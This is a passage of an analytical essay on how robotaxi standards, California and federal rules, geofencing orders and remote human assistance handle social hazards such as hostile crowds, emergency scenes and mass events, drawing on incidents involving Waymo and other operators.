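ISO wants the boundary of an operational design domain (ODD) to be objective. ASAM, an industry group working on a computer-readable format for ODDs, likewise requires every attribute to be measurable and verifiable. Engineers with rain gauges will get roughly the same figure and agree on whether the car should be out, but people watching a crowd may disagree about whether it is angry and have no instrument to settle the question.

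Some conditions that go along with trouble are easier to measure:

| Possible limit | How to measure it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A match, march or festival | Published place and time | Unplanned gatherings |
| A packed street | People per square metre | Small hostile groups |
| A police operation | Police vehicles or flashing lights | The minutes before police arrive |
| A closed area | An order from officials | Anything officials haven't reported yet |
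| A hostile mood | No agreed measure | – |

The first four limits would be worth having. A company could avoid some bad encounters at little cost, and without new AI, by keeping its cars a few streets away from a stadium when a match ends. But none of the four would cover the night street, where there is no event, dense crowd, police or order. A limit that did cover it would require the car to recognise a quarrel, which it can't do.

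A crowd can also change much faster than the weather. Heavy rain usually shows up on radar before it arrives, so a company can call its cars in. A celebration can turn dangerous with a robotaxi already in the middle of it, as happened in Chinatown. The car's presence can also provoke a crowd, whereas it has no effect on the weather.

### Leaving the limits in the middle of a crowd

Khastgir requires the driving system to monitor the conditions in its ODD as it drives. In practice, the software takes a reading for each condition from a sensor, the map, the clock or a data feed, and compares it with the stated limit. A limit can depend on another condition, so a car might be allowed to drive at 70 miles an hour in the dry but only 40 in the rain. If the car is about to leave its limits, it can switch to a reduced mode of driving or carry out a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which ends in the minimal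 risk condition. During trials, a human dispatcher can do the monitoring instead.

ISO accepts that no operational design domain (ODD) will cover everything a car meets, so it expects every car to have a fallback, such as pulling over. But engineers designed the fallback with collisions in mind. In Khastgir's definition, the purpose of the minimal risk condition is to "reduce the risk of a crash". Pulling over does that well in a snowstorm. Next to a street fight, a stopped car is more likely to be attacked, even though it is less likely to hit someone.

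Simply adding "violent crowds" to the list of forbidden conditions could make matters worse. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in 2026, requires a company to state its ODD and certify that its cars can't drive themselves outside it. If a company excluded violent crowds and a peaceful crowd turned violent around one of its cars, a strict reading of the certification would require the car to stop driving itself when its passengers most needed it to leave.

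However, the company must also describe how its car reacts outside the ODD, and the rules allow the car to keep driving until it reaches a safe place to stop. That is the better design for social hazards. The entry would have to forbid the car from driving towards a hostile crowd but still let it drive away from one.

California's DMV requires companies to list any conditions in which their cars can't drive reliably. These include weather, traffic, types of road and "other known domain constraints", a phrase broad enough to include riots. A company must also explain how its cars identify bad weather, but not how they identify disorder. It has little reason to volunteer a restriction on driving near violence, because it would then have to show how its cars detected violence and would need the state's approval to remove the restriction later.

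### Hazards without a fault

Two other standards address the problem more directly. One is ISO 21448, published in 2022, which covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, a subject engineers call "safety of the intended functionality". For example, a car's cameras and computers may all work properly while its software treats an armed arrest as an ordinary junction. The standard's term for this kind of weakness is "functional insufficiency".

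ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazards and search for unknown ones, through analysis, simulation and driving, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. An unknown hazard can quickly become a known one. Once the video from Los Angeles was online, no robotaxi company could reasonably treat driving into an armed police stop as an unknown hazard.

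The standard is less helpful with malicious people. It covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver relying too much on an assistance system, but leaves out cyberattacks and deliberate abuse. A stranger who traps a robotaxi by standing in front of it doesn't clearly belong to either category, because he isn't a user of the car and hasn't tampered with it. He is exploiting the fact that it is designed to stop for people.

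UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 that Koopman helped to write, is better suited to covering hostile people. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the car is acceptably safe where it will operate. The argument must address long checklists of topics, including road users who behave strangely and people who deliberately interfere with the car. After launch, the company must keep collecting evidence that could prove its argument wrong.

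However, UL 4600 doesn't specify what a car should do. A company could argue that locked doors and a stationary car protect passengers well enough, and an independent assessor would have to judge whether the evidence supported that. Sherman Watson's broken windscreen would be evidence against that argument. The standard probably has to be this flexible because it covers shuttles, lorries and robotaxis, but as a result two companies could both comply while handling an attack very differently.

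California now also requires applicants for a first permit to carry the public to describe a safety case. It must cover several areas, including the safety of the intended function, in line with the relevant standards. The department can bring in outside experts to review it. A reviewer could ask how the car deals with hostile crowds, but the rules don't require anyone to ask.

### Closing downtown Los Angeles

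People can impose limits that the car's software can't determine. Waymo did this in June 2025, after people protesting against immigration raids set several of its cars on fire in Los Angeles over a weekend. 404 Media's *Waymo Pauses Service in Downtown LA Neighborhood* (2025) reports that the company stopped its cars from driving into downtown, where the protests were, but kept operating in the rest of the city.

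Closing an area to the cars is crude, but it works. Someone at the company watches the news, draws a boundary on a map and sends it to every car. Nobody has to define a hostile mood, and the cars only have to detect their own position. The closure also protects people outside the cars, because a robotaxi kept out of the area can't block an ambulance or be set alight next to a building there.

In Los Angeles, Waymo closed the area too late, after the cars had burned. Protests had been going on for a couple of days by then, so it could have acted sooner. 404 Media could not find out whether protesters had ordered the cars, ridden in them or just come across them in traffic. If people did order them, an earlier closure would have prevented that too.

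### California's two-minute rule

Since 1 July 2026, officials in California have been able to order an area closed to driverless cars themselves. The law, as reproduced by FindLaw, allows police officers, emergency dispatchers and other responders to send a company an "emergency geofencing message", which identifies a place and directs the cars to leave or avoid it. California DMV turned this into permit conditions for robotaxi companies:

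- Staff must answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, at any hour when the cars are on public roads.
- Each car must have a two-way voice link through which an official standing nearby can reach staff within 30 seconds.
- Staff must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs.
- Within two minutes of receiving a geofencing message, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The official decides how long the closure lasts and can extend it.

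The law defines an emergency as "a sudden, unexpected occurrence demanding immediate action" to protect life, health, property or essential services. A riot or a shooting clearly qualifies, and a large street fight probably does. A planned march or a Lunar New Year party doesn't qualify until something goes wrong, so the company would still have to decide for itself whether to avoid them.

According to California DMV's announcement of the rules, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), any driverless car already inside the zone must exit. The rules themselves are less strict. They set a deadline for the company to send its instruction, but no deadline for the cars to leave. That is sensible, since a car surrounded by people can't leave without pushing through them, but it also means that an order doesn't help a passenger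 who is already trapped.

Two minutes is a quick response for a company, but a robotaxi travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 1.3 kilometres in that time. It could be well outside the zone when the message goes out and in the middle of it before the instruction arrives. Before sending the message, an official also has to know about the emergency and decide on a boundary. This process would have been far too slow for the Los Angeles arrest, where Waymo says its car was gone within 15 seconds.

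The new power made no difference in the Interstate 280 incident, four months after the law took effect, because the Highway Patrol never contacted Waymo. Officers who need to clear debris within a few minutes are unlikely to message a robotaxi company first, and they shouldn't have to. The rule is much better suited to long emergencies, such as a riot, a siege or a large fire, when most of the cars that might cause trouble haven't arrived yet.

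The state can also penalise companies afterwards. Police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the department can reduce a company's fleet or restrict where, when and on what types of road it drives. If the department finds an "imminent hazard", it can act at once, as it did over Waymo's freeway driving.

Some of these requirements may not hold up in court. The legal blog Inside Global Tech points out that the federal government regulates vehicle design, so federal law might override California's requirement for a two-way voice device in each car. The geofencing orders look more likely to stand, because they control where cars may go, which states have always regulated. Other states are also tightening their rules. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) describes new Texas rules that will require licences and emergency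 response plans.

### Who loses the service

A company could go further and keep its cars out of districts it considers dangerous, either at night or at all times. The objection is that this punishes residents for what a few people do, or for what outsiders think of the area. Someone who finishes a shift at two in the morning in a poor neighbourhood may especially need a taxi and be less likely to own a car. If the company judged districts by reputation, it would also adopt the racial bias that distorts people's impressions of crime.

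The company could reasonably reply that it owes its passengers a safe ride, and that a robotaxi can't calm an attacker by talking, as a local driver might. If attacks really were far more common in one district, continuing normal service there would expose passengers, many of them residents, to a risk the company knew about.

The length of a closure matters a great deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that robotaxis make 60 trips an hour in a district between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m., and that serious trouble breaks out there during those hours five times a year and lasts two hours each time. Closing the district only during the trouble would take away 600 trips a year. Closing it every night would take away about 175,000, nearly all of them on nights when nothing happened. The nightly closure would prevent more incidents, because it would also cover the minutes before anyone at the company knew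 about the trouble. It's hard to see how covering those few minutes could justify losing almost 300 times as many trips.

A short closure can also do harm, because people running from a shooting may badly want a ride, and clearing every robotaxi from the area removes one way out. The company could reduce this harm by picking people up at the edge of the zone, where the cars would also be out of the ambulances' way.

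California's rules partly check permanent exclusions. Before it launches, a company must give local authorities a list of every public road where its cars will operate, with the days and hours, so a council could see which neighbourhoods the company had left out. The company needs fresh approval to expand into new areas or change its hours. Withdrawing from an area isn't on the list of changes that need approval, so a company could probably stop serving a district without permission.

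### The July 2026 letter

On 8 July, NHTSA (2026), the federal road-safety regulator, wrote to the developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers. Jonathan Morrison, who runs the agency, wrote that it had documented cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

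Morrison called this failure a "functional insufficiency", a term from ISO 21448 that engineers would have understood as a weakness in the design that they were responsible for finding. Morrison also wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" Koopman, too, rejects rarity as an excuse.

A camera can pick out each of the warning signs in the letter individually, so the demand is reasonable, and a company would have no good excuse for a car that ignored a lit flare. But the letter doesn't mention weapons, fights or hostile crowds. A company could fix everything on Morrison's list and its car could still drive past the men on the night street.

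The letter wasn't a binding rule. Fischer (2026), in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, an alert for the law firm Holland & Knight, notes that the letter named no company and set no performance standard. TNW's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* adds that it specified no penalties. TNW thinks the details point to Waymo. It cites a TechCrunch investigation that found at least six incidents up to March in which emergency workers had to take control of a Waymo.

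About three weeks later, Morrison reported in a speech, *SAE ATS Keynote*, that several developers had already responded with plans and that one response had included a recall. NHTSA also began to replace its 2017 voluntary guidance on driverless cars. The new chapters will cover remote assistance and dealings with emergency workers, and the agency is taking comments on them for a year. NACTO, an association of city transport officials, sent NHTSA detailed recommendations in September, which it introduces in *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026).

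Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced a bill in Congress that would turn much of this into federal law. According to Fischer, the bill would create a national emergency hotline rule with the same 30-second limit as California's, and would let officials issue notices keeping driverless cars out of an area for up to 72 hours. NHTSA would have two years to set minimum standards for how the cars behave around emergency workers, and companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties.

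The Interstate 280 incident came about four months after the letter. One incident can't show that the companies ignored Morrison, but it was the kind of failure he had complained about. California's regulator, not his, acted first.

### What a good driver would have to do

American regulators are also working on a performance standard that would test how well driverless cars drive. Federal law makes this difficult because it requires safety standards to be objective. Morrison also wants any test of driving competence to be practicable and repeatable. NHTSA is developing the tests with a consortium run by SAE, under a three-year agreement that Fischer values at $5 million. NHTSA aims to have competency standards within the first year, by about mid-2027, and to base binding rules on them afterwards.

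It is easy to imagine an objective test of an emergency scene that any laboratory could repeat. Engineers could park two police cars across a road, light some flares, and require the driverless car to stop at least 30 metres away and then turn round within a minute. A test for a fight brewing on a street at night would be much harder to write. Actors could stand in two groups with a bat, but the engineers would have to decide how threatening they should look, and a company could train its cars to recognise the staged version. The American standards will therefore probably cover police lines and flares long before they cover fights.

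The United Nations' World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations has agreed on a looser framework for automated driving. It relies mainly on the company's safety case and safety management system, backed up by audits and tests. The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. Under rules like these, an assessor could ask a company how its car would respond to a hostile crowd and refuse approval if the answer was poor.

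Morrison called the framework a starting point but considers it too vague for American law. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, made a similar complaint about the draft in February. They are right that a manufacturer can't certify its own cars against a rule without knowing what the rule requires. But a vague rule may be the only kind that covers social hazards, because precise rules will be limited to what engineers can stage on a test track.

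Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must publish safety principles intended to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The government has aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, with smaller passenger pilots before then.

That test would be easy to apply to the arrest in Los Angeles, because a careful and competent driver who saw officers pointing guns at a man on the ground would not turn towards them. Fulop and Watson could also base an argument on it, since such a driver might well have pulled away from their attackers while there was room.

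However, regulators could apply it to a car's overall safety record instead of to each decision. Waymo might then pass comfortably on its injury figures, even if its cars sometimes drove into arrests. The night street would be difficult either way, because some careful drivers would turn round and others would carry on. A regulator could fairly require only what nearly all of them would do, which is to slow down and look.

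## Can a remote human supply the missing judgement?

A robotaxi that can't make sense of a street can slow down, as a human driver would, and ask a person to look. Every American operator employs staff for this, and much of what is public about their work comes from letters that seven companies wrote to Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, in February and March 2026. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, compared its staff to the dispatchers who advise human truckers.

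When a Motional car encounters an ambiguous situation, such as unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, it stops and sends the assistance centre a description of the situation and a proposed plan. An agent approves the plan or suggests another path, such as two lane changes to get round a blockage. The car's software checks the suggestion against current sensor data and follows it only if the way is safe. If this doesn't solve the problem, the car stays where it is and Motional may send somebody to it.

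When a Waymo car requests help, the request goes to whichever qualified agent is free, and the car keeps making its own decisions while it waits. The agent sees live pictures from the car's outside cameras, usually answers within seconds, and then takes a request from another car. Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. Some requests are as simple as checking whether the cabin is clean. A senior group based in the United States, the Event Response Team, handles crashes and dealings with the police.

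Remote help works well when a car has stopped and someone needs to decide what it should do next. After a Waymo hit a student crossing a street in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan phoned the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

### Advising and driving

Six of the seven companies told Markey that their staff don't drive the cars. Waymo has one tool that is close to remote driving, which lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, but nobody had used it outside training.

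Tesla gives its remote staff more control. They can move a car a short distance forwards or backwards, lock or unlock the doors, and change the destination. As a last resort, they can take control of a stopped car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Tesla said this lets it move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it.

The low speed limit makes sense because a remote driver always sees the road slightly late. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car covers about 3.3 metres in that time at 40 kilometres an hour, but only 1.3 metres at Tesla's limit of 10 miles an hour. However, that limit is about 4.5 metres per second, so a man running at 5 metres per second could keep up with the car. Tesla also restricts what staff can do depending on the car's situation, and it didn't say whether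 they could drive away with an attacker beside the door.

Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, rejects the distinction between advising and driving. He argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that what matters is whether the car and the human are safe together. In his article on edge cases, he says this depends on whether the car requests help when it needs it, the assistant understands the scene, there is time and authority to act, and dangerous mistakes are rare.

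### Will the car ask?

On the night street, the robotaxi's lane is clear, and its software may assign high confidence to driving on. If so, the car won't send a request for help. Waymo's remote agents don't watch cars that haven't sent one, so no agent will see the men until the car has passed them.

For social hazards, the weakest part of remote assistance is the car's ability to recognise when it needs help. Koopman writes that machine learning tends to be overconfident in just the situations it hasn't learned to handle. He told the New York Times that the result can be "spectacularly stupid failure", in an article The Star reprinted as *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*.

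The same article describes a ride that Elliot Slade and his fiancée took in May 2026. Their Waymo entered a freeway construction zone, swerved through the cones and sped up in the closed lane while police officers shouted at it to stop. Slade pressed the button for support, but nobody answered until the car had left the freeway. A passenger can raise the alarm when the software doesn't, but this only helps if someone is in the car, isn't looking at a phone and gets an answer from support.

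A company could set its cars to request help on much weaker signs of danger. Waymo now carries about 500,000 paid trips a week. If one trip in 20 produced a false alarm about a social hazard, as in the invented example of the detector, staff would get 25,000 needless requests a week. At a minute each, that is about 417 hours of work, or two or three people working around the clock. Even if every request came during 16 hours of weekend nights, 26 people could handle them. That would be a large share of the roughly 70 agents Waymo has on duty, but it is possible. It is harder to build a detector that raises even a weak alarm on the streets where there is real danger.

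### What the assistant can see

A person watching the night street through a camera would probably do better than the software. Troscianko's untrained viewers, who also watched on a screen, could tell which security-camera clips were leading up to violence, but they had seen the build-up. A remote assistant who joins when the car asks for help may see two groups of men and a bat but miss the oncoming car that reversed away ten seconds earlier. Koopman argues that remote assistants may need to review what happened before the request.

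Sound would help too, since shouting might be the best evidence that the men aren't friends. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, lets its staff see and hear what the car's sensors pick up. Motional's staff get only the outside sensors and cameras, so they can't see or hear that a passenger is terrified. This protects passengers' privacy on the many trips when nothing is wrong, and a company could keep the cabin feed off until a passenger presses a button for help.

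The wording of the request can also mislead the agent. In the Austin school-bus case, the car sent a narrow question about the bus's signals. A robotaxi on the night street might send a question about whether its lane is open, and an agent could truthfully answer yes. The software chooses the question, so if it has misclassified a fight as a routing problem, it will send a question about the route. A broader question, such as whether the agent would drive down this street, would use more of the agent's judgement but take longer to answer.

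### Time to act and permission to act

On the night street, the robotaxi has a little over five seconds before it reaches the men. Network delay takes up little of that time. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds between a car and the company's American centres, and 250 milliseconds for its centres abroad. Over a round trip, the extra delay to a centre abroad adds about two metres of driving. Understanding the scene takes much longer, potentially tens of seconds for a complex scene by Koopman's estimate. In 20 seconds, the car would travel more than 200 metres.

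The car therefore has to stop, or nearly stop, before it gets an answer. If it stops 20 metres from the men and the agent takes 20 seconds to respond, one of them could walk up to it in about 13 seconds. The agent might then refuse to direct the car away, as Waymo's staff have done when someone was standing close to a car.

During the attack on Doug Fulop in January 2026, the support staff understood the situation and had time to act, but did not have permission to do so. The Star reported that Waymo told the passengers they would be fine with the doors locked.

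There are good reasons for such a rule. The cameras may not show a remote agent everyone who is touching the car, and no company wants to have to justify an employee's order to drive forward while someone was leaning on it. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, then Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path. It then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

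Fulop answered that passengers deserve more protection when someone is trying to attack them. He stopped using Waymo for a time and said he would avoid it at night unless the company changed its policy. The policy still applied on 9 May, when one of Sherman Watson's attackers grabbed the bumper and remote support declined to move the car, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026).

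Fulop is right that a rule with no exceptions wastes the judgement of the people on the phone. But giving them permission to move the car might not have been enough. Waymo's software can reject a suggested path that it classifies as unsafe, and it could well do so when a man is touching the car. The company would have to change the software as well as the instructions to its staff.

Passengers can call for help, but that doesn't give them control of the car. Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo* described, around the end of 2024, an emergency button in Waymo's app that tells customer support to contact the police. Tesla's passengers can also talk to remote staff. A button that sounded the horn would have given Watson one of the things he wanted without the risk of running anyone over.

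Koopman told Gazetteer SF that a call-centre worker would probably need longer to work out what was happening than the passenger had. He thought a small team of crisis specialists with full control of the car might do better, although companies would then have to settle who was responsible for the specialists' actions. His worry about time applies best to an attack with a knife or a gun. The attacks on Fulop and Watson lasted long enough for a specialist to look at every camera and wait for a clear way out.

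A person at the scene can do more, but has to get there first. Axios reported that at the Austin shooting, the police officer took about 30 seconds to get into the Waymo after scanning its code, and nearly a minute more to take over from the software and drive it away.

### Keeping mistakes rare

All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would not follow dangerous advice. That is believable when the sensors can detect the danger. Waymo gave the example of a car that delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it.

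The school-bus case shows the limit of this protection. The software could not identify the signals with confidence, so it had little to check the agent's wrong answer against. The same problem would arise if a car requested help in judging whether the men on the night street were dangerous. If the agent mistook them for friends, the car would drive on, because its sensors would show a clear lane.

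False alarms make such mistakes more likely. With the invented detector, only one alarm in 112 is real, so an agent who tells every car to proceed will be right 99 per cent of the time and may stop looking properly. Airport security services face the same problem, and some insert pictures of weapons into X-ray scans to keep staff alert. A robotaxi company could similarly show its agents recorded street scenes whose outcomes it knows.

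Waymo judges its agents on correctness and speed. It decertifies agents who make mistakes and retrains them before they take live requests again. This works well for questions with a checkable answer, like the colour of a traffic light, but badly for the night street, since nobody may ever learn whether the fight broke out. Pressure to answer quickly could also make agents more biased, as it did Payne's participants.

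### Markey's investigation

Senator Edward J. Markey's office published *Remote Back Seat Operators* on 31 March 2026, basing its findings on the companies' letters and their answers to follow-up questions.

| Company | What staff may do | Where they work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | Advise | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 at worst |
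| Motional | Advise | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 back to it |
| Nuro | Advise | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, and drive slowly as a last resort | Texas, California | Not given |
| Waymo | Advise, with a 2 mph tool for fast roads | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 ms, or 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Advise | United States | 333 ms at worst |

Waymo was the only company with staff overseas. About half of its agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey called this an unprecedented safety risk because those agents haven't passed an American driving test. Waymo replied that it trains them on local road rules, retrains them every six months, and gives the most complex tasks to its American team.

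The criticism of overseas agents is reasonable for questions about traffic law. It matters less for social hazards, since an agent in Manila can recognise men about to fight about as well as one in Michigan, and neither is likely to know that a bar on that street in Los Angeles closes at two. Being overseas doesn't explain the error in the school-bus case, because that agent was in Michigan. Markey's staff also wondered whether the agent had an American licence or was working with a slow connection.

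All seven companies refused to disclose how often staff intervene. Waymo argued that the figure would give competitors insight into its engineering, and that the number of requests means little because the cars resolve most of them alone. May Mobility said that companies count interventions differently, so comparisons could mislead. Nuro warned that publishing operational details could create security risks.

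May Mobility's point is fair, since a car that often requests help may be safer than one that rarely does. But none of this explains why a regulator shouldn't see the figures in confidence. Motional shared a useful figure without obvious harm, reporting that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 per cent. For social hazards, the most valuable figure would be how often a car should have requested help but didn't. A company could estimate this only by having people review ordinary trips.

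Senator Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and said he was working on a bill to set standards for where staff work, their qualifications, connection delays and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The requests came in so fast that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion.

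A calculation with invented figures shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 3,000 cars each ask for help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds of an agent's time. On average, 25 agents are busy. If 800 of the cars start asking every five minutes, the company needs about 98 agents. If it has only 70, it can't keep up, even if all of them are trained for that kind of request. Cars waiting for an answer can also block the cars behind them, which may then ask for help too.

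*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state utilities commission, gives the city's account and includes figures from Waymo. The company had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and they stopped for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions. Many cars must have stopped more than once, although both The Star and SFCTA, the county transport authority, give roughly the same figure as the number of cars. In 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on, which leaves up to 64 cases in which someone had to retrieve it.

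Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls totalled two hours and 36 minutes, most of it spent on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. A stalled Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. A dispatcher was still on hold about that car 21 minutes after the city had told driverless car companies to avoid the area. California's rule that companies must answer such calls within 30 seconds took effect the following July.

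SFMTA did not blame Waymo for everything, since the power cut itself caused delays and most of the extra emergency calls were unrelated to robotaxis. Waymo's explanation and the city's evidence both point to a shortage of human help. Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March. It had set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first, but it wouldn't tell the city how many cars it had for each remote agent.

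Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars ran into trouble. Waymo suspended service at 5:55 p.m., more than three hours after firefighters reached the substation. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith also sees a design problem. He has argued for years that the engineering definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard, and the Waymos had stopped in junctions and traffic lanes.

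A passenger under attack that evening might have joined the same queue. Riots and earthquakes would also produce many requests at once, just when passengers most needed an answer. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. That should shorten the queue, and it is sensible at those junctions because the rule is clear. Reducing requests would be the wrong remedy for hostile crowds, where the cars probably request help too rarely already.

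### The Fourth of July

Waymo had prepared for the fireworks on 4 July 2026, which drew more than 100,000 people to San Francisco's waterfront. It put an employee in the city's emergency centre, restricted where passengers could hail its cars, and had a team ready to drive any that got stuck by hand. Even so, reports of stalled Waymos began more than two hours before the 9:30 p.m. show. Some of the cars ran out of battery, and tow trucks couldn't reach them through the traffic. Some motorists sat behind robotaxis for more than three hours.

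San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to the state that Waymo's cars had struggled with the growing numbers of vehicles and pedestrians even before the fireworks. By the end of the show, they had blocked key streets and brought traffic to a standstill, trapping the city's shuttle buses, KQED reported. Waymo accepted that its cars "contributed to congestion" but said several factors had caused the problems. It also pointed to the Super Bowl and World Cup matches it had served, according to Barmann. Uber also blamed Waymo, but the two companies compete for passengers in the city.

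Remote advice was of limited use by then, because an agent can suggest a path only if there is somewhere to go, and a car with a flat battery can't follow one. Human judgement would have been more useful earlier in the evening, when someone could have sent the cars home before the streets filled up.

Two Waymos also drove over exploding fireworks. One was empty and caught fire, according to a company spokesperson's statement quoted in UnderscoreSF's *SF's Fleet of Self-Driving Cars Prove Their Biggest Ops Are Fireworks* (2026). Rose Peterson and her fiancé were in the other. It had stopped at a junction when a man ran into the road, put a firework down in front of them and lit it. The car drove forward and the firework went off underneath. The car kept going, smelling of burning, until it stalled at another junction, where the couple got out and walked.

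Any remote assistant who saw the man light the fuse would have told the car to wait. But the firework would have gone off within seconds, so the car would have had to recognise the danger and stay still before the assistant could respond.
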